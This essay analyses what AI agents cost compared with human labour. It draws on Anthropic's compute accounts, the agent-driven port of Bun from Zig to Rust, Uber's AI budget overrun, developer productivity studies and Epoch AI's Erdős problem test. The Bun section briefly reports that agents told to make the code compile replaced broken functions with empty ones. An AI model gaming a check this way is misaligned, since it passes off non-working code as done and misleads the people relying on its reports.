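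The high ratio of spending on chips to spending on people mostly reflects the cost of training models and running experiments, rather than the use of research agents. Minimax's figures end in September 2025 and Z.ai's in June 2025, when agents could do much less than they can now, and both companies were already spending far more on chips than on people.

Adding agents that cost as much as the entire human staff would have raised total expenses by 15% at Minimax, 23% at Z.ai and at most 30% at Anthropic. The increase would be much larger at a law firm or a call centre, where pay makes up most of the budget. A laboratory could therefore pay human wages for agents, or a few times human wages for a smaller number of them, without changing how its budget is broadly divided.

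### What the chips could earn instead

Even if Anthropic can afford to run an agent, it could use the same chips for other work. The company told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Its customers had noticed the shortage by April, when Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying users running into usage limits and outages. Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and, as CNN Chile reports, assigns them where they are most productive. It does not disclose how it makes those decisions.

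An internal research agent may use chips that could otherwise serve paying customers, in which case its opportunity cost is the revenue that Anthropic gives up. That cost depends on how much revenue one more dollar of serving would bring in. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving customers, but this is an average over all customers, so the revenue lost for each dollar of chips given to an agent may be different.

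The marginal figure is probably lower. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains, many customers pay by the token, while individual users can pay a fixed monthly fee. Lifting a subscriber's usage limit might prevent a cancellation, but it brings in nothing that month because the subscriber has already paid. Selling much more may also require lower prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Extra capacity also costs more when the company has to rent it at short notice. Some sales may also help competitors. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were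 breaking its terms of service, probably including rival laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers.

However, an interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* says that AI companies would currently rather limit usage than raise prices. If so, some customers whom Anthropic turns away would have paid more than the posted price, and its average revenue understates what the scarcest hours of compute could sell for.

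The quarterly results allow a rough check. The compute figures for the first two quarters below are calculated from a ratio of revenue to compute that Tom's Hardware gives for the second quarter.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute | Extra revenue per extra dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.10 | $3.20 |
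| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.70 | $1.30 |

In the third quarter, each additional dollar of compute came with $1.30 of additional revenue. These numbers cover all compute, including research, so they don't measure the marginal revenue from serving. Anthropic also decided on much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and revenue in one quarter may depend on research from an earlier one. Still, the gap between $6.80 and $1.30 shows that using the average to price an internal agent could give a badly wrong answer.

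It also matters whether an agent's price refers to the cost of its chips or the posted price of its tokens. If an agent uses $10 of compute an hour and that is what the chips cost Anthropic, customers might have paid anywhere from about $13 to $68 for the same hour of computing, with the two figures above as loose bounds. If $10 is instead the posted price of the agent's tokens, a waiting customer would have paid $10 for them, and the chips would have cost Anthropic about $1.50 at the average ratio. Outside estimates of agent costs nearly always start from posted prices, so they overstate what a laboratory spends but roughly match the revenue it gives up when paying customers are waiting.

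Demand for a service aimed at office workers presumably drops at night and on weekends, which frees chips for research agents. The laboratory could otherwise use those chips for training runs and experiments, so running agents means giving up the research that work would have produced.

### Why research can outbid customers

Anthropic spent at least two and a half times as much on compute for research and training as on compute for paying customers, while it was turning customers away. If the company divided its compute sensibly, it must have expected the research and training to be worth more than the sales it gave up.

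AI laboratories keep spending on research partly because their models go out of date quickly. OnlyCFO (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, cites a disclosure that models released in the six months to September brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A conventional software company can sell an existing product for years, but a laboratory that stopped developing new models might lose most of its sales within a year. OnlyCFO therefore doubts that Anthropic's gross margin is comparable with other companies'. Counting an arbitrary half of research and development as a cost of serving cuts that margin for the first half of the year from about 85% to 55.5%.

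Research also makes every chip more useful. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Anthropic's account of "compute multipliers", discoveries that let it train an equally intelligent model with less compute. With a multiplier of four, the company can use 25 units of compute to train a model that used to need 100, or use 100 units to train one that would have needed 400. Multipliers also combine, so two separate discoveries worth a factor of two each give a factor of four. For a company that cannot buy enough chips, such a discovery has the same effect as getting more of them.

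According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because of a lower price and better efficiency, without hurting the company's margins. If Anthropic's own cost per task fell by the same proportion, the same chips can now serve two-thirds more tasks. A 40% saving on the first half's serving costs would be about $950 million.

A research agent that found one-hundredth of such a saving would save the laboratory $9.5 million over six months, enough to pay for 950 hours of the agent's work at $10,000 an hour. Ord's imagined price could therefore make sense for efficiency research at a company of this size, though it would be absurd for almost any office job. The same discovery would be worth more to a laboratory with a larger compute bill. The calculation assumes that the agent finds something that people or cheaper agents would have missed or found much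 later.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reads the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus as "closing the loop", which means having AI systems build their own successors. On his reading, the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company that believes this will keep paying for research agents even when each one loses money by ordinary accounting, because it compares their cost with the value of the whole business. The belief could be wrong, and a prospectus is also written to attract investors.

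### What the research agents do

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. It described a closed loop, in which agents build and train new models, as a future stage but gave no date for it. By September, Claude was writing more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, according to Financial Express. The average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint.

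The amount of code written is a weak measure of research. An agent can write a lot of code for an experiment that was not worth running, and code is now so cheap to produce that engineers may ask for more of it. Anthropic's headcount nearly tripled over the year to September, so the company has so far paid for agents in addition to employees.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a more direct measure. It rates how far Claude carries out the company's AI research and development on its own. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" under 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August, meaning that it ran the work while people supervised. But Anthropic chose the definitions and used its own models to make the ratings. If those models overrate how independently other models work, the index will be too high, and outsiders can't check the underlying work. The index also doesn't measure the value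 of the work, and the part Claude leads could be the most routine quarter of the total.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim, too, is based on the company's own measurements. People still direct the work and set the company's research priorities. More than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

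Researchers' help can cost a laboratory more than the agent's inference. If an agent uses $10 of inference an hour on a six-hour task, the inference costs $60. If half of the successful runs also need an hour of help from a researcher whose time costs $300, that help adds an average of $150 per successful run, for a total of $210. The laboratory would save money by switching to a system that needed no help, as long as that system cost less than $210, or $35 an hour. A laboratory therefore has a reason to pay more for inference when the extra spending saves its researchers' time.

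An independent test suggests that AI agents can handle the engineering in research but struggle with other parts of it. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

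Two cases prove little about the success rate. Even if the judges would have accepted half of all such results, they would still reject two in a row a quarter of the time. They may also have held the agents to a high standard on questions they knew intimately. But the rejections help explain how a laboratory's agents could write nearly all of its code and lead a quarter of its work while people still supplied most of the judgement about which results were worth having. Successful engineering does not lower the cost per accepted result if the person who asked the question rejects the answer. These measures do not show whether research is faster overall, but Rijo reports that Anthropic's own estimates indicate it "may imminently meet" its formal definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

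### A bill for 30,000 agents

Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents on one of its platforms, between five and six for every employee. It has not published what they cost. If each ran all year at an assumed $10 an hour, the bill would be

30,000 agents × 8,760 hours × $10 = $2.6 billion

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending at least $11.9 billion a year on training, research and internal use, so the agents would cost up to 22% of that. If they worked only a quarter of the time, they would cost about $660 million a year.

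The hourly rate is the weakest part of this calculation. The estimates based on METR's tests, such as $13 for GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks, give the cost of doing what a person does in an hour, and an agent may do several times that much work in an hour. If it worked five times as fast as a person, the $13 rate would come to $65 for each hour it ran. But an agent that spends most of its time waiting for an experiment to finish uses few tokens and could cost far less than $10 an hour.

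The table shows how the bill changes with the rate. Its last two columns compare the bill with Anthropic's total compute spending at the third-quarter pace, about $39 billion a year.

| Cost per agent-hour | Annual bill for 30,000 agents | Share of all compute spending | Agents that a tenth of compute spending could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.26 billion | 0.7% | 450,000 |
| $10 | $2.6 billion | 7% | 45,000 |
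| $100 | $26 billion | 67% | 4,500 |
| $1,000 | $263 billion | 667% | 450 |
| $10,000 | $2.6 trillion | 6,670% | 45 |

At $10 an hour, these agents would not be expensive in the sense relevant to the cost objection. Running one continuously for a year would cost $87,600, while 2,000 hours of a person's work at METR's rate of $150 an hour would cost $300,000. Unless the agents accomplish very little, Anthropic would be buying a large amount of cheap labour. The number of agents is therefore some evidence of how useful the company finds them, but little evidence of whether it would pay more for them than for people. Showing that it would requires the hourly cost of particular agents and the value of their accepted work, and no laboratory has published both.

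The cost of tokens also excludes the experiments that agents run. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. At those proportions, $2.6 billion of inference would come with $6 billion to $24 billion of experiments. The upper figure is twice Anthropic's annualized spending on training, research and internal use in the first half, so its agents must on average run cheaper experiments, work fewer hours or cost less than the example assumes. If experiments do make up that share of the cost, halving the price of inference would reduce the total cost of agent research by only 5% to 15%.

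At the prices in the bottom rows of the table, even the richest buyer could run only a limited number of agents. At $1,000 an hour, a tenth of Anthropic's compute spending would support 450 agents, which would be a useful addition to a staff of 5,300 if they were better than the people already there. At Ord's $10,000 an hour, it would support 45, and the company could use them only on the few problems where one discovery would pay for years of inference.

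## Software companies that pay more for AI than planned

Most software companies buy agents from AI labs to write ordinary code, and in 2026 several spent far more on them than they had budgeted. A company's total bill is hard to judge without knowing what work it paid for. One job from May 2026 is easier to judge because its scope and token bill are known, and the cost of having people do it can be estimated.

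### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. It has over 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on it. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to free much of the memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. The Rust language catches many such mistakes before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust while changing Bun's behaviour as little as possible. Sumner had an interest in a good result, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5.

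Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before running agents on all 1,448. About 50 workflows then ran over 11 days, with up to 64 agents at a time. Typically one agent wrote the code, two looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The first full translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents worked through in batches. Sumner supervised alone, reading the output and changing the instructions when something went wrong. At one point, agents he had told to make the code compile were replacing broken functions with empty ones.

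The work used 5.9 billion new input tokens, 690 million output tokens and 72 billion cached tokens, which the system had already processed and could reread at a discount. Sumner puts the total at about $165,000 at posted prices, which matches rates of $10, $50 and $1 per million tokens, respectively. At those rates, the cached tokens cost $72,000, compared with $720,000 without the discount.

Willison points out that Anthropic's employees don't pay for their tokens, so nobody paid the $165,000 that an outside customer would have paid. At the average ratio of revenue to serving costs in Anthropic's accounts, serving those tokens would have cost the company about $24,000.

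Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours in total. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, that comes to $900,000. At the median yearly pay that Willison cites for Uber's software engineers in the United States, $330,000, it comes to $990,000. That pay works out to $165 an hour. If Sumner worked 12 hours a day for the 11 days, his time at that rate would add about $22,000 to the agents' bill and bring the cost of the port to $187,000, about a fifth of either estimate. This leaves out the test machines and the repairs and security reviews that followed.

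The agents would have cost less than the engineers even if his estimate of a year was much too high. To match the agents' cost of $187,000, three engineers at $165 an hour would have had to translate half a million lines in a little over nine weeks.

But the team would never have spent a year on the port. Sumner says it would have meant a year without bug fixes, security fixes or new features, and that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the same kinds of bugs indefinitely. The most the port could be worth was therefore the value of a more stable Bun, minus whatever the team could have achieved by tightening its Zig code, rather than the engineers' wages. Sumner gives no dollar figure for that value. He reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs, runs 2% to 5% faster on his benchmarks and no longer leaks about 3 megabytes each time a program uses Bun to bundle its code. The port's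 speed mattered because it cut a year-long freeze to less than two weeks. That speed came mostly from running agents in parallel, since one agent working alone could have needed as long as two years.

A human reviewer could not have read a million new lines closely in 11 days. Bun already had a test suite written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the old and new programs. On one Linux system, the suite made about 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port only after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and he confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and they caught errors in code that had compiled cleanly. Nineteen known regressions still got through, and the team later fixed them.

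The test suite kept the cost of human checking (R in the formula for the cost per accepted result) very low. A company without such tests would have to write them first or pay people to inspect the code. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code since June, and Willison found signs of it in his own copy.

### Uber's lost budget

Uber's overrun, by contrast, is well known, but there is no clear list of what the money bought. By April 2026, the company had spent its AI coding budget for the whole year. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told Bratton, in *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*, that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". Uber had encouraged its engineers to use Claude Code as much as possible and ranked them by how much they used it.

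Uber's AI overrun was large compared with its plan but probably small compared with its other costs. Orosa reports in *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over* that Claude Code had spread across roughly 5,000 engineers and that heavy users each ran up $2,000 a month. If all 5,000 had been heavy users, the bill would have been $120 million a year, or 3.5% of the $3.4 billion Uber spent on research and development in 2025. Willison adds that Uber must have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become.

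Uber's executives disagreed about the return on its AI spending, or at least measured it differently. In May, the chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said he could not connect the rising use of Claude Code to more useful features for customers (Angelo, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, 2026). On the second-quarter earnings call, the chief financial officer said engineers' code output was doubling (News Anyway, *Uber's Tokenmaxxing Era Ends as CTO Signals Shift to AI Efficiency*, 2026). Both could be right, because engineers can write twice as much code without customers getting twice as many features.

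Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, as Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported in June. Willison calculates that an engineer who reached the cap on two tools would spend $36,000 a year on them, about 11% of the median pay package.

The company also looked for waste. Uber treated its spending as a product of separate parts, which come down to

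spending = number of requests × average tokens in a request × average price of a token

Uber further broke down the number of requests by how many people used the tools and how they worked in each session. Weekly requests grew 9.4-fold from February while total spending "relatively stabilized". If spending ended at its February level, the average request became 89% cheaper, and if spending tripled before levelling off, about two-thirds cheaper. Uber matched the caching period to how long engineers pause in their work, chose models by benchmark results instead of using one default, and flagged wasteful sessions automatically. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that engineers could also see what they were spending per hour. Some of the saving may have come from lower posted prices or smaller requests, so the drop in cost per request doesn't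 measure how much Uber had wasted in the spring.

### Bills larger than a salary

Max Linder, a software engineer in Stockholm, told the New York Times that he probably spent more than his salary on Claude. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, cites him along with reports of heavy users whose monthly bills exceeded $150,000. At $150,000 a month, a user would spend $1.8 million a year, about five and a half times Uber's median pay package.

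Such a bill can still be worth paying. In 11 days, Sumner's agents used tokens worth half of Uber's median yearly pay package, but they did work that would have taken three people a year. The bill should be compared with the pay of those three people rather than that of the one person running the agents. An engineer who spends $150,000 in a month on 64 agents may save money if their work is useful, but even $5,000 is wasted if nobody uses the code. Without a list of accepted work, readers can't tell from the reports of large bills whether the money was well spent.

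Jensen Huang, Nvidia's CEO, thinks most companies have the opposite problem. In March 2026, he said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens, according to The Decoder. He compared an engineer who used only $5,000 worth to a chip designer who insisted on paper and pencil. Asked whether Nvidia was spending about $2 billion a year on tokens for its engineers, he answered, "We're trying to," R&D World reports.

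Nvidia sells the chips that produce most of those tokens, so it would profit if other employers adopted Huang's ratio. Fortune (2026) put its data-centre revenue at $62.3 billion for a single quarter. Huang called the example a thought experiment. Elsewhere he proposed giving engineers tokens worth about half their base pay so that they could be "amplified 10 times". The tokens would be a bargain if engineers became ten times as productive, but he offered no measurement of the gain.

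### Caps, cheaper models and more tokens

Most of the companies in these reports kept buying AI but started to limit how employees used it. According to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026), Meta and AT&T capped use, and Amazon stopped ranking employees by usage. Microsoft reportedly cancelled most of its direct Claude Code licences in May and moved engineers to its own GitHub Copilot. According to Business Standard's *Enterprises face a reckoning in their AI costs*, it then cut employees' token spending in August, while Apple was lowering its daily limit per employee from $300 to $200 and planned to lower it to $100. Apple's limits are still generous, since an employee who reached $200 on each of 250 working days would spend $50,000 a year.

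Another response is routing, or sending easy tasks to cheaper models and hard ones to the best. This can fail to save money when the cheaper model has to work much longer. Researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Microsoft tried models on more than 6,800 tasks, and in 32% of cases the model with the lower token price cost more to use. Hindustan Times' *Spending on AI Is Becoming Almost Impossible for Businesses to Budget* gives an example in which Gemini 3 Flash used $14 of tokens and failed, while the higher-priced Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded for $1. It also cites a survey in which only 11% of nearly 400 businesses could forecast their AI spending accurately, so an overrun is weak evidence that a company knowingly chose to pay more.

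The total bill can rise even while prices fall. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450%. At half the price, 5.5 times as many tokens cost 2.75 times as much in total. More recently, data from Ramp, which manages business expenses, show that companies' spending has slowed while their token use has continued to grow. In IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, said that competition between the leading laboratories had pushed prices down and that buyers were still choosing the best models. The slowdown in spending looks more like a response to lower prices than a sign that companies are giving up on AI.

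### What a developer's tokens buy

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized software company that had no token limits. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before merging. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

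The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That growth includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They estimated in their main analysis that AI use at its April 2026 level raised output to 1.46 times what it would have been without AI. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the estimate may partly reflect which developers were keenest. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

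Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. If AI raised output by 46%, about 14 of each developer's 44.3 monthly pull requests were extra, at a token cost of $61 each. If it raised output by 14%, only about five or six were extra, at roughly $156 each. Both figures are well below the $1,300 or so in pay that each pull request would have cost from an engineer on Uber's median package who produced 21.2 a month.

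Whether that is a good price depends on what the extra code is worth. Suppose that an engineer's work is worth what the company pays for it. The AI spending then pays for itself if it raises the engineer's useful output by at least

required gain = AI spending / pay

The table uses Uber's median pay package except in Huang's example. The Ramp figure, reported in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026), is for the companies that use AI most. It covers all their employees, so their average pay may be lower than Uber's median.

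| Yearly AI spending per person | Yearly pay | Required gain in useful output |
|---|---|---|
| $10,300, at the April 2026 rate in He and colleagues' study | $330,000 | 3% |
| $36,000, Uber's cap on two tools | $330,000 | 11% |
| $50,000, Apple's $200 daily cap | $330,000 | 15% |
| $90,000, the heaviest-spending companies in Ramp's data | $330,000 | 27% |
| $250,000, Huang's example | $500,000 | 50% |
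| $1.8 million, a bill of $150,000 a month | $330,000 | 545% |

The company in the study spent about one twenty-fourth of what Huang recommends and may have got nearly 50% more pull requests. Huang's larger budget would have to buy at least that much extra useful work to pay for itself.

Pull requests are an imperfect measure of useful work, especially when a manager has made them the target. The researchers found little sign that developers had split their work to raise the count. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of pull requests for features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. But reviewers could not keep up. The load on each one doubled, and the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that obvious failures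 did not become more common but doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code that nobody understands. The researchers did not measure what the added code was worth to the company or its customers.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, came closer to measuring that. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, by combining public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, to reduce the distortion from hidden AI use by supposed non-users. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

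The gains shrink at each stage because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI output and the human effort at the next stage, which means AI output is a poor substitute for that effort. If AI code and human review start with equal weight in a single stage with this elasticity, and review stays fixed, doubling the code raises the stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Such a company gains little from doubling its token budget a second time, however well it pays its engineers.

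If the extra releases were as valuable as the others, a 30% gain would still be enough for every row of the table except the last two. But in four app stores, the researchers found that more new apps have appeared since mid-2025, while the total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need longer to find them. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, so it can't be used to tell what Uber got for its money.

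### What high pay explains

A software company can treat a large AI bill as a minor expense because its engineers are highly paid. A 1% gain in useful output is worth $3,300 a year from an engineer who costs $330,000, but only $600 from an employee who costs $60,000. Spending Uber's full cap of $36,000 a year would require an 11% gain from the engineer to break even, but a 60% gain from the other employee. Companies will therefore buy expensive tools for their best-paid staff first, even if the tools raise everyone's output by the same percentage.

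Engineers' pay doesn't explain why the bills grew so quickly or why companies then cut them. Spending per developer grew twentyfold in nine months at the company that He and colleagues studied, and pay can hardly have grown that much. Better tools must account for some of the growth, but targets for AI use also contributed. Uber and Amazon ranked employees by usage, and Meta considered it in performance reviews. Willison quotes an engineer at a company with such a ranking who described copying the company's code and telling an AI to rewrite all of it in Zig while the engineer worked on something else. That job could produce a token bill much like the Bun port's, but Sumner's team needed its rewrite, tested it and used it.

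To find out which AI spending is worthwhile, a company has to track accepted work instead of tokens. Business Today's *Accenture's $29 Claude cap raises a question for Indian IT* reports that Coforge, an Indian technology services company, recommends measuring the cost per unit of work delivered. The caps show that managers doubted the value of unlimited use, but they are a cruder test because a monthly limit could stop an engineer from starting a job that would have justified exceeding it.

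None of these companies has shown that it knowingly paid an agent more than people would have charged for the same work. The Bun port, which had the clearest return, cost about a fifth of the estimate for having people do it. The overruns came from employees buying far more agent work than their managers expected. Some of that work was cheap compared with an engineer's time, and some wasn't worth doing at any price.

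## Open mathematical problems and the price of a solution

Engineers could have ported Bun, so their wages give an estimate of what the work would have cost. There is no such estimate for a theorem that no one has managed to prove, so a buyer can judge the price of a proof only by the value of the result.

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of questions, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them on a website. For a test that the research organisation Epoch AI ran, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain that he wanted problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

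The oldest of these problems dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n different whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two selections add up to the same total. Powers of two have this property; for example, every selection from 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n.

An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem and has to stop after $300 or 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, which used over $220,000 of computing, Astra solved five problems, including the one from 1931, for which it showed that N can be an arbitrarily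 small fraction of 2^n.

### What each solution cost

The run capped at $300 a problem cost at most $20,400, or $10,200 for each of its two solutions. Counting all attempts, the five solutions cost at least $44,000 each.

Some attempts in the capped run cost more than the cap. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software charged for tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that reached the limit therefore cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices, which excluded a $405 solution to the 1931 problem. The table shows the run with and without this correction. Its second and last rows are calculated from the costs Adamczewski and Bloom report for individual attempts.

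| What the calculation includes | Spending | Problems solved | Cost per problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped run, at $300 a problem | $20,400 | 2 | $10,200 |
| Capped run, at what it really spent | $36,000 to $38,000 | 3 | $12,000 to $12,700 |
| All attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |
| Only the cheapest success on each problem | $1,586 | 5 | $317 |

The $317 in the last row understates the price of solving a famous open problem, because nobody knew beforehand which five problems Astra would solve and a buyer would have had to pay for the failures as well. Astra's 14 successful attempts together cost less than $4,600, about 2% of the total.

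The average rose after the capped run because Epoch AI kept paying for attempts at problems that Astra had already failed to solve, and for repeat attempts at problems it had already solved. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, so eight of those ten solutions were repeats, although some used different arguments. On 56 other problems, 172 attempts produced no solution. If the $220,000 includes the capped run, the spending after that run added only two solved problems, at a cost of at least $90,000 each.

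Neither average predicts what it would cost to solve a particular problem. A solution to problem 74 cost $159 on average, while the cost per solution for the 56 problems that Astra never solved is unknown and could be infinite. Adamczewski and Bloom say the extra attempts indicate that "spending more finds more", and four of the successes cost over $300. But the cost per newly solved problem rose about sevenfold, a steep increase even for a rich buyer.

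A better model helped more than a bigger budget. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Astra solved five of these and failed at least once on each of the other 12. At least five of those 12 must be among the 56 problems that it tried repeatedly. Many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs that OpenAI had produced with a newer, unreleased model.

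### The price of a mathematician

Suppose a research mathematician costs $150,000 a year, including overheads. This figure is invented, and the true cost varies a great deal between countries and universities. At that rate, $10,200 pays for about three and a half weeks of work, $44,000 for three and a half months, and $90,000 for just over seven months. To match the average cost across all of Astra's attempts, the mathematician would have to solve three or four problems of this standard every year, which would be an extraordinary career. Astra therefore looks cheap by comparison.

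The comparison is still weak, because nobody knows how long a person would have needed. Mathematicians had worked on most of these problems for decades, and paying one to work for another year might have produced nothing. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem can sometimes be solved by a small change in existing methods that everyone had missed. Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, open since 1962, is surprisingly short. A mathematician who happened to have the same idea could have written it up for far less than $44,000.

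The comparison also favours Astra because its successes were picked out of 68 problems after the fact. A department that needed one particular conjecture resolved would probably have paid for failed attempts and got nothing. A mathematician might fail too, but a salary also pays for teaching, understanding other people's work and finding questions worth asking. In this test, Erdős and Bloom had already supplied the questions. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

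### Why checkable answers suit heavy spending

If the models had written ordinary prose, each of the 66 attempts in the capped run that don't count as solutions could have ended with a long, plausible but wrong argument, and an expert might have had to read them all. Lean rejects the failures automatically at almost no cost, so mathematicians need to look only at the successes.

This changes the earlier formula for the cost per accepted result, which charges for a human check on every attempt. At Astra's success rate in the capped run, a solution takes 34 attempts on average. Suppose an expert charges $1,000 to read a proof, which is again an invented figure. If the expert has to read every attempt, a solution costs

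34 × ($300 + $1,000) = $44,200

If the expert reads only the proof that Lean accepts, it costs

34 × $300 + $1,000 = $11,200

A buyer with automatic checking can therefore accept a low success rate and run the attempts in parallel. Astra's two counted solutions took about 15 and 16 hours. With enough computing power, a buyer could run 68 such attempts in about 16 hours, instead of the roughly six weeks they would take one after another. If experts had to check 68 prose proofs, the buyer would lose most of the time saved.

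Checking prose proofs can require a lot of reading. In the second round of First Proof, a test that uses such proofs, four AI systems produced 39 submissions, and the organisers needed thirty expert referees to review them, with two or three people on each submission. They would have to repeat that work for every new system.

Machine checking adds expense, though. A prose proof can cite a known theorem in one line, but if nobody has written that theorem in Lean, the AI has to prove it from more basic results. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model solved in 18 pages of prose. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. An agent limited to $300 could find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, so the test may understate what the models can do.

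Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether it is new or interesting. Scientific American reports that one of the results OpenAI published in August seemed less original after experts examined it, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Bloom still describes Astra's five solutions as not properly "digested". Automatic checking lets him postpone that work until he knows the proofs are correct.

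### 722 manuscripts and too few readers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from its unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI estimated that an average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service.

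That average has the same weakness as the $317 figure if it leaves out the problems that led to nothing. If all 4,000 problems took three hours each, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Someone has to check the rest by reading the argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 more. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the errors. Infobae credits outside experts.

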